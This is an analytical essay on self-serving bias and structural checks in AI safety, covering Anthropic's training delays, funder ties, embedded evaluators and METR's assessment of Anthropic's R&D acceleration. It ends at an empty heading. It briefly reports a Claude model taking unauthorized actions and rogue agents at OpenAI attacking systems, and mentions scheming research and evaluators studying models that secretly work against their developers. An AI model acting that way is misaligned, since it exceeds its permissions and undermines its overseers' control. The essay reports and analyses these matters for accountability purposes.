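Anthropic slowed its training of new models twice in 2026. In late summer it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after two incidents reported in July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Axios reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old work. This was a substantial sacrifice, although almost any company would do something after an embarrassing failure.

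The second slowdown is more informative because no incident forced it. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said this was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it.

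The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It will delay pretraining again if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security in January. Smaller research projects are continuing in the meantime.

Amodei announced a 14-day rule at the same time. For two weeks after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research on making later models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security research. The aim is to give people time to study a new model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so the company is voluntarily accepting about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it wants for everyone. This is a modest step, but waiting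 is harder for a company when its competitors don't have to.

Tech Trenches argues that none of this costs Anthropic much. Anthropic released new models in September and on November 9, so the products that bring in money this quarter arrived on schedule. The newsletter also observes that the company's warnings keep coming close to its product launches and fundraising, although its writer admits having no proof that anyone planned this. The pattern is weak evidence because Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that almost any warning would come close to one or the other.

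Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay, but the rise doesn't show that it cost Anthropic nothing. Funds that track an important stock index had to buy the shares that day, and Mynavi News adds that investors also noticed the part of the essay in which Amodei described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it had bought from other companies.

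### What outsiders can verify

Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its October 26 filing for a stock listing. It disclosed that it had "recently" decided to put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to better protect its models against theft. It included this among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and cost it revenue. Tech Trenches, which quotes the filing, complains that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership.

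This complaint is less damaging than it sounds, because the same delay can be good for safety and bad for business. The filing makes the delay more believable, since a false statement in it could have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits, and the company had no obvious reason to invent bad news for people about to buy its shares. It also shows that the decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei announced it. His essay gave better alignment as an additional reason for waiting.

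But the filing doesn't show when pretraining would otherwise have started. If Anthropic was short of computers or behind on its engineering, it may have given up less than six weeks. Outsiders can't observe the January start either, and they have no published criteria for judging whether the company is ready. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and hasn't said that anyone will audit its records. By contrast, outsiders could see when ordinary customers got access to Mythos, although only Anthropic knows when it first had the models.

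A deeper limit of this evidence is that Anthropic has given up revenue and months of its lead, but never its place at or near the frontier. Under its own policy, it commits to a delay only when it is clearly ahead or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures. So its sacrifices are good evidence that profit doesn't decide everything at Anthropic, but they don't test whether it is biased about the need to be at the frontier. People who had weighed the frontier argument fairly and accepted it would also refuse to give up that place.

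### OpenAI on two of the signs

OpenAI is no clearer about what would change its plan. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published a statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement includes no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. The promise has the same weakness as Amodei's, because the company making it also decides when it applies. Anthropic has at least published some conditions under which it would delay, although they depend on its competitors.

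OpenAI looks better than its critics might expect on safety steps that delay its own work. According to Nolan, it disclosed a pause in some of its advanced training before Anthropic did. Axios reports that both companies have released models to selected partners first and slowed some launches. Anthropic's summer pause is weaker evidence of unusual restraint because its main rival did something similar after a worse incident.

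Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls on advanced chips sold to China, while Anthropic still supports them. The controls should help both companies by holding back Chinese rivals, so that benefit alone can't explain why only Anthropic still backs them. The difference slightly favors Anthropic, but one policy isn't enough for a fair comparison. That would require a list of OpenAI's delayed launches and refused sales like the one Amodei wrote for Anthropic. He wrote his list only because Calvin had criticized him in public.

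## The stakes of funders, research groups and critics

Nathan Calvin, whose criticism prompted Amodei's list, works for an advocacy group, and such groups usually depend on donations. Most organizations that test frontier models, study alignment or campaign for a halt do too. They don't sell AI models, but their staff have more money, influence and respect when other people believe their organization's theory of change.

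### How funders choose

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for stricter AI laws, published a long complaint about the five largest institutional funders of AI safety. He argued that they choose grants mostly by intuition and favor research over political advocacy. He had once helped run competitions for public homelessness grants, where a written rubric gave a housing program up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had promised. Reviewers at the Long-Term Future Fund gave each AI proposal a single score from −5 to +5, and applicants had no rubric showing how to earn points. Open Philanthropy had published its main considerations, such as an applicant's theory of change and track record, but weighed them "holistically".

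Unwritten criteria leave more room for bias. By his count, the funders' teams had about four people with a research background for every political advocate. Those with a research background may find research proposals easier to appreciate, and may be friends with the researchers who write them. They could therefore favor research while sincerely believing that they judged every proposal on its merits.

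The funders have several replies. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that for many policy goals the funder didn't know whether success would help or harm society, so it often paid for research to find out. That is a sensible way to begin, but a funder can always feel that it needs more research before it acts. American tax law is also less generous to people who donate to lobbying groups, which makes money for those groups scarcer. One grantmaker feared that applicants would do things only to score points, such as holding hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff.

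Funders also get almost no feedback, because nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant prevented the way a malaria charity can count cases. One grantmaker suggested comparing projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right. A rubric would make it harder for reviewers to hold friends and strangers to different standards, but it wouldn't solve the feedback problem, because it can only score things people can see, such as papers or meetings, and those come early in a theory of change.

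The complainant had a stake too. All five funders had turned down his group, which closed for lack of money, and he concluded that the best use of AI safety money was advocacy. In 2026 a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving for another funder wrote that talented people underrate grantmaking as a career. He estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time, and said he had seen promising proposals fail because nobody had time to evaluate them. Both conclusions are suspicious convergences, but both could be true. The staff shortage would also explain some of the vague rejection letters without any bias, since overworked grantmakers have little time to write detailed ones.

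### Ties between funders and labs

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety work there. It reasoned that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. This is the frontier argument from a donor's point of view. That October, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, one of the groups that worked only on risk, an eighth as much over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

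Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also listed questions for judging its OpenAI grant later, including whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did. It correctly predicted that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, but that doesn't show that the grant made OpenAI safer. The personal ties don't show that Karnofsky misjudged the grant, either. Still, the partnership brought Open Philanthropy a board seat and friendships with leading researchers, and Karnofsky would have found it awkward to conclude that his housemates were making the world more dangerous.

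Outsiders can allow for ties like these only if they know about them. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing them by default in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, staff who investigate grants must still list their relationships internally. The legal team can then recommend telling the other approvers, adding an independent reviewer or taking the person off the grant. These rules may well improve the decisions, but they don't help a reader judge how much weight to give a grant's approval as evidence.

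Most of the ties are now to Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and works there himself. She sits on the board of GiveWell, a charity evaluator he co-founded. According to GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures*, two charity leaders served in February 2025 on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, and Amodei recuses herself from GiveWell's decisions about them and their charities. Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune has supplied most of Coefficient's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. The Associated Press reports that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

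In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, about the impression that it is the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger said it definitely isn't, and that Coefficient lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. But Smith calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to handle much of the new giving, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Coefficient also gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents. A funder with old ties to Anthropic's leaders had therefore funded a group investigating Anthropic's main rival. However, OpenAI chose the investigators itself, and nobody seems to have shown that Coefficient's funding affected the findings.

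### Gifts from AI shareholders

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes Karnofsky as writing in early 2026 that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. Anthropic's scaling policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But a nonprofit that hopes for a large donation from employees has a reason to review Anthropic gently, even if it owns no shares.

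Most of the money hasn't arrived, because many employees can't give away the bulk of their shares until next spring. There seems to be no public tally of what they have already given to groups that assess Anthropic. The company matches employees' stock donations with more stock, so the gifts will be larger. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if AI shares crash, the money for scrutinizing AI companies will shrink just as the case for scrutiny grows stronger. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has the same problem. It plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, and most of its wealth is a 26 percent stake in the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

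Possible recipients have different rules on money from AI labs and their staff. In March Transformer reported that Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI labs, while the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from lab staff. METR's founder, Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, within limits, but METR now refuses all such donations. It tightened its policy instead of loosening it as the possible gifts grew into the billions and the limits were about to bind. METR could afford this because other donors committed about $71 million in the six months before its August 2026 funding update. A small group with one nervous donor would find it much harder to refuse such gifts.

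Groups that campaign against AI companies can't expect much money from those companies' shareholders. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. That would be a serious failing, but the refusal alone doesn't prove it, since Coefficient turns down most applicants for many different reasons. A leader of Coefficient's AI governance team has written that frontier companies are creating enormous risks and that Coefficient's grantees criticize them too rarely. Someone protecting Anthropic would be unlikely to say this, although a funder can welcome criticism of a company without wanting to pay for a campaign to stop the company.

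### Why research groups favor their own techniques

A researcher who has spent five years on one technique for making AI safe knows its successes in detail and knows other techniques mostly from papers. She tends to define the problem as one her technique can address, and to measure progress by that definition. If a different technique mattered more, her skills would lose much of their value and her students would have much worse job prospects. She may still be right about her technique, because people choose the techniques they find promising and then learn things that outsiders miss.

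Money and fashion can spread such a preference through a whole field. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers, has grown very quickly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge "misguided" and blames Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. His own organization has research priorities too, so he isn't a neutral judge either. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, gave a friendlier explanation in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A field can grow like this without anyone misjudging the evidence. Growth can also reverse, and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its own interpretability work.

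Researchers can also have a stake in finding danger. Someone known for finding scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, gains when tests make a model look dangerous, while the lab that built it gains when it looks safe. A paper quoted in the same article compares research on scheming with research on ape language 50 years ago, which went wrong partly through confirmation bias. The paper warns that most scheming studies are written by a small, tight-knit group who already expect powerful AI soon and may read too much into what the models do.

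One partial remedy is to ask the members of six teams to rank the other five teams' techniques. If every team would rank its own technique first, those first places carry no information, but a technique that all five competitors would rank second, behind only their own, probably deserves attention.

### Depending on access and on one funder

Groups that test frontier models need cooperation from the companies that build them. METR takes no money from AI companies but heavily uses the free access they give it to their models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see private evidence. METR says the companies could approve which of that evidence it published but had no editorial control.

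When a company can approve which evidence an evaluator publishes, readers can be misled even if every published sentence is true. Suppose the evaluator sees five reassuring facts and five worrying ones, and the company approves all the reassuring facts but only two of the others. Readers then see five reassuring facts and two worrying ones, although the evaluator found equal numbers of each. An evaluator with editorial control can correct for this by stating a conclusion based on everything it saw, but it knows that a company it embarrasses may be less helpful next time.

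When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original. Publishing both makes it easier for outsiders to notice whether a company's response has softened an evaluator's judgment. Researchers inside labs have less protection from this kind of pressure. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Researchers sometimes avoided a project altogether because they expected trouble.

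A dominant funder can have a similar effect without telling grantees what to think. Applicants learn which ideas sound fundable, and leaders who already agree with the funder get money to hire more people. Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds a large share of AI safety philanthropy, and has asked other donors to help correct its blind spots. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone.

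### What campaigners for a halt gain

If superhuman AI turned out to be fairly safe, a group that campaigns to stop it would have little reason to exist. Alarm also brings such groups donations, interviews and followers. In one online dispute, a critic claimed that MIRI's leaders have an even stronger financial motive for their beliefs than the founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work. The critic argued that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have skills and experience that are hard to use elsewhere.

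A researcher who disagrees with both men about many things called this nonsense. He thought AI companies would value the two men's experience at more than $1 million a year, and that their endorsement of a company's work could be worth billions. Another commenter defended the second figure, arguing that talented people who now stay away would join the company. Others found these figures almost as implausible. One replied that Yudkowsky lacks the skills for an entry-level research job at an AI company. Another estimated that Meta's superintelligence staff earn $4.4 billion a year in total. Even assuming that people who build AI care what Yudkowsky thinks of it, an endorsement that made a tenth of these staff 10 percent more productive for ten years would be worth $440 million.

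Both sides were arguing only about what the two men could earn elsewhere. A person's financial stake in a belief is what he earns by keeping it minus what he would earn after giving it up. If a campaigner earns $200,000 a year and could earn $80,000 elsewhere, changing his mind would cost him $120,000 a year. A founder who closed a company in which he held $50 million of shares could lose more than 400 times that, even if he found a good job the next day. The campaigner might feel his loss more, because the founder could still pay his rent. So the critic has a point about dependence but is probably wrong about the size of the stakes, unless the startup's shares are worth very little.

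An endorsement that a company had obviously bought from MIRI's leaders would persuade hardly anyone, so it is unlikely to be worth billions. Their not selling one is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be if they were passing up a fortune. Reputation is probably a larger stake for them than money. Yudkowsky founded MIRI about 25 years ago and is famous for his warnings, so he would find it painful to announce that they had been mistaken.

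### How MIRI gave up its plan

MIRI once had a theory of change that resembled the frontier argument. Around 2013 its plan was for a small team to solve the underlying theory and then build a self-improving "Friendly AI" itself, although people who followed it closely disagree about how well this describes its strategy. In 2020 MIRI announced that the main research program it began in 2017 had not worked out. In early 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would prioritize public communication and policy. It now wants governments to stop anyone from building self-improving AI of the kind it had planned.

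Organizations rarely admit that their main work has failed, but MIRI had no customers or shareholders to reassure, and its 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy was for general support rather than one line of research. MIRI had also kept its goal, surviving the arrival of superhuman AI, separate from its method. The method was easy to abandon because its first step was mathematics. A defender of MIRI argues that an organization can drop this kind of plan without much harm when it fails, whereas a company that has spent billions on computers must keep selling something.

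MIRI's failure also supported its main belief. If the people who had worked longest on alignment couldn't solve it, the danger looked greater and warning the public became more urgent. MIRI's leaders could drop the strategy without concluding that the world no longer needed MIRI. OpenAI's leaders likewise changed their methods several times and kept their organization. MIRI's change still took honesty, because it made years of its researchers' specialized work look much less useful. But accepting good evidence that superhuman AI is safer than MIRI expects would be harder, because it would threaten the organization itself.

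### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor the companies they regulate. Such capture could happen because safety rules have fixed costs, which are easier for large companies to bear. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent of it, while a startup with $50 million spends 20 percent. The large company might support the law for that reason, perhaps without its leaders realizing it.

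But the warnings are older than the companies that could profit from them. Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom were writing about dangerous AI in the early 2000s, when most academics considered the subject fringe and there was no frontier AI business to protect. Regulatory capture could explain why a company supports a particular rule, but not where the worry came from. The details of the rule are better evidence of whether the company is seeking capture. An exemption for small developers would be hard to square with that motive. Overriding stricter state laws, as Anthropic's leaked draft would have done, fits it better, although the draft would have relieved Anthropic's rivals of those laws too.

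The accusers benefit too. Albergotti calls the charge "a convenient line" for people in the White House who want faster AI development and for some of Anthropic's competitors. If the warnings are a sales tactic, an official who opposes regulation doesn't have to answer them. An investor whose companies would bear the cost of new rules can oppose them while appearing to defend small businesses. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government. None of this shows that he is wrong, and he had a more respectable reason for suspicion. In Albergotti's account, Sacks saw gradual progress and a competitive market where others had predicted disaster, so he would naturally wonder why a company kept warning of danger.

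Liron Shapira accuses Anthropic of nearly the opposite. He says that by building AI, the company makes the safety problem look solvable and makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. Critics thus use the same commercial interest to explain why Anthropic would exaggerate the danger and why it would play it down, so that interest is weak evidence that Anthropic does either.

### Comparing the stakes

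Everyone in this debate gains something from being believed, but their positions are far from equal.

| Who | What they gain if people believe them | How hard it is to change course | Harm if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Shares, revenue, influence over rivals and law | Very hard for founders; employees can find other jobs but may lose shares | They could hasten a catastrophe that nobody can undo |
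| Funders | Influence over the field, new donors | Fairly easy, since they can fund something else next year, though friendships complicate it | Many groups make the same mistake at once |
| Evaluators | Access, donations, a name for fairness | Moderately easy, since labs and governments want their skills | False reassurance or needless alarm |
| Technical research groups | Grants, students, standing for their technique | Hard for specialists | People rely on a weak safeguard |
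| Campaigners for a halt | Donations, attention, standing | Costs little money but a lot of reputation | If they succeed, delayed benefits and perhaps a lead for a country that cheats |
| Opponents of regulation | Lower costs, faster growth, political support | Varies; investors can sell, but officials must reverse themselves in public | No rules when a dangerous model appears |

Anthropic's founders would keep an average of $4 billion each after fulfilling their pledges, while METR raised a total of about $71 million in six months. This difference doesn't make the founders dozens of times as biased. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents on a fixed fee were also biased, and paying them to favor their clients made no significant difference. A campaigner on a modest salary may be as unable to see the other side as a billionaire.

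The damage from bias depends more on who can act alone. A lab can decide by itself to train a more capable model, and if its judgment is biased, the whole world shares the risk. A campaign for a halt has to persuade several governments, which will also hear from AI companies, investors and patients waiting for cures. Extinction would be permanent, whereas governments could lift a mistaken halt, although not in time for people who died waiting for a delayed medicine. So even if a lab and a campaign group are equally biased, it is fair to demand stronger evidence from the lab before it acts.

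## Structural checks and how well they work

Asking a lab for stronger evidence only helps if someone who doesn't share the lab's stake in the answer can judge that evidence. A structural check is a rule or arrangement that limits the effect of bias without relying on people to notice their own. Checks differ in how much control they leave with the organization. A reasoning exercise for managers leaves the organization in full control, while a compulsory audit leaves it with very little.

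### Exercises in reasoning

Warning people about self-serving bias did little in the lawsuit experiments, but having them list the weaknesses of their own side's case helped. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked some of their MBA students to do this before predicting the judge's award. The gap between the two sides' predictions was under $5,000 in these pairs and almost $22,000 in the others, and the share of pairs that failed to settle was 4 percent rather than 35 percent. The study had only 49 pairs, and the main replication of the basic experiment found a smaller bias, so the exercise is probably less effective than it appears here.

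The choice of task matters too. When the researchers had students write the most convincing essay for the other side, the pairs did not settle more often. Perhaps students find it hard to forget a weakness they have found in their own case, but can write a good essay for their opponent without believing it.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Without special instructions, people thought the study that agreed with them was better done, and both sides came away more convinced. Asking people to be as objective as a judge made no difference. But the bias disappeared among people who had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite. When a rival lab publishes a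 new safety policy, staff who count it as proof of their own lab's influence could similarly ask whether they would have counted its absence as proof that they had none.

These exercises help people weigh the evidence they have. They can't supply evidence that nobody gathered, and they don't correct for selection effects. The 309 hypothetical founders had all reasoned honestly, and they wouldn't have learned from listing weaknesses that 691 other people had considered the same question and decided against founding a lab. Managers can also do the exercises carelessly, or only on minor questions, and no outsider would know.

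Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which a member role-played the minority view. The sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas. In a related experiment by Nemeth and colleagues, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think up new arguments for the view they already held.

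An AI company would therefore do better to keep its real dissenters, but they are the people most likely to leave. Jacob Coxon, for example, stayed at Anthropic for four months. Most people who think the company shouldn't exist never apply. The company could hire such people as outside critics and let them pick their own questions, although a critic who hopes for another contract also has a financial stake.

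### Disclosure

An organization that discloses a stake leaves its audience to correct for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly, with suggestions from advisers who had studied it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guesser was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the guesser guessed high suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when they did.

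The guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were worse. The advisers may have inflated their advice because they expected a discount. They may also have felt that guessers who had been warned could look after themselves.

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow his advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when somebody else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Many who would have had to disclose one turned it down, and their advice improved.

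So disclosure may do the most good when an organization can refuse the stake, as METR refuses donations from the staff of frontier labs. Anthropic can't refuse its own revenue. And a reader who sees a list of shareholdings still doesn't know how much they have biased the organization's judgment, so she can't tell how much to discount its claims.

### Promises to stop

An organization can decide early, before it has much to lose by stopping, what would make it stop. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

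OpenAI itself judges whether these conditions hold. It can decide that a rival isn't careful enough, that AGI is more than two years away, or that OpenAI is just as close. Each judgment leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and any one of them lets OpenAI keep its business. It was still competing with Anthropic in late 2026, when some forecasters expected AI to take over AI research within a year or so. Its leaders may sincerely believe that the clause doesn't apply. In a race this close, neither company is clearly going to build AGI "before" the other, so the clause may never apply to the kind of race it was meant to prevent.

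Medical researchers have a better version of this check. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, ended a trial of combined hormone therapy about three years early because breast cancers had passed a limit the researchers had set in advance. An independent board had been monitoring the results and recommended stopping, so the people running the trial didn't have to decide on their own whether to end something they had worked on for five years.

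An AI company could promise to open talks with a named rival if the rival seemed likely to build AGI within two years. Every three months, it would ask five outside forecasters for the probability, and the promise would take effect if their median answer passed 50 percent. The company could still break the promise, but not by quietly concluding that the condition hadn't been met. Something would also have to prevent the company from rewriting the rule, since Anthropic rewrote its own pause commitment before it had ever led to a pause.

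### Boards and trustees

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are now both public benefit corporations, and Delaware law gives their directors wide discretion in balancing profit against the public good. Courts will generally accept an informed and disinterested decision unless no sensible person would approve it. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict of interest for this purpose.

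Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Since Anthropic's listing, a worried charity could in principle buy $2 million of shares and sue, but it would probably lose. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, the legal scholars Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2021) examined the charters of public benefit corporations and concluded that their stated purposes were too vague to be legally significant.

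Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be a stronger check. Under the design Anthropic announced in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company hold a special class of stock that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. A majority of the board can replace the chief executive, which no evaluator or critic can do. The trustees can also request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. But the 2023 design allowed a large enough majority of the other shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees also depend on the company for much of what they know about it.

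In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had a board like this, whose directors answered to no shareholders. They dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

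The episode shows that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive can give a board very little power if the staff can leave and take most of the company's value with them. It doesn't show that the board was right, since the directors explained themselves badly and the staff may have had good reasons to trust Altman. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, expresses doubt that either company's structure can reliably resist such pressure. Anthropic's trustees would face a harder version of the problem, because far more money now depends on the company's share price.

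### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose or remove its supervisors.

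Anthropic began giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

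The rules on publication matter as much as the access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

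Earlier reviews gave Anthropic more power. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic could veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. In May, METR had also published a harsh review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. It found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion and relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. So Anthropic has let serious criticism through, but an unused veto can still make a reviewer cautious, and outsiders can't tell how many reviews were never written.

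Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers.

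OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also makes it harder to publish a worried employee's account of something that left no other trace. Hearing such accounts is one of the main reasons to have evaluators on site. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

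### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence so far of what this kind of check can do comes from a separate METR project that Anthropic had arranged before Amodei's commitment. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. This matters for the frontier argument because faster research at a leading lab is one of the downsides that the lab's other work has to outweigh.

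A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The team interviewed about 15 staff members and saw internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and gradable results, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

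The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Staff said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight, partly because the figure came from informal polls.

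In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a threshold Anthropic had set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said it was still below the threshold, with a speed-up that was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2".

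METR also read the private version of that report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

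This evidence is valuable because outsiders can rarely compare what a company publishes with what it writes for itself, but it doesn't clearly show self-serving bias. The people who wrote the private version knew they might have passed the threshold, so leaving that out of the public version looks more like careful wording than self-deception. The belief that an estimate just under the threshold was probably too high is more plausibly biased, but it could also have been an honest judgment about poor data.

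The understatement doesn't seem to have hidden an immediate catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, while finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. But an early warning is meant to come before the danger, and the public didn't receive this one until November.

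### What Anthropic kept back

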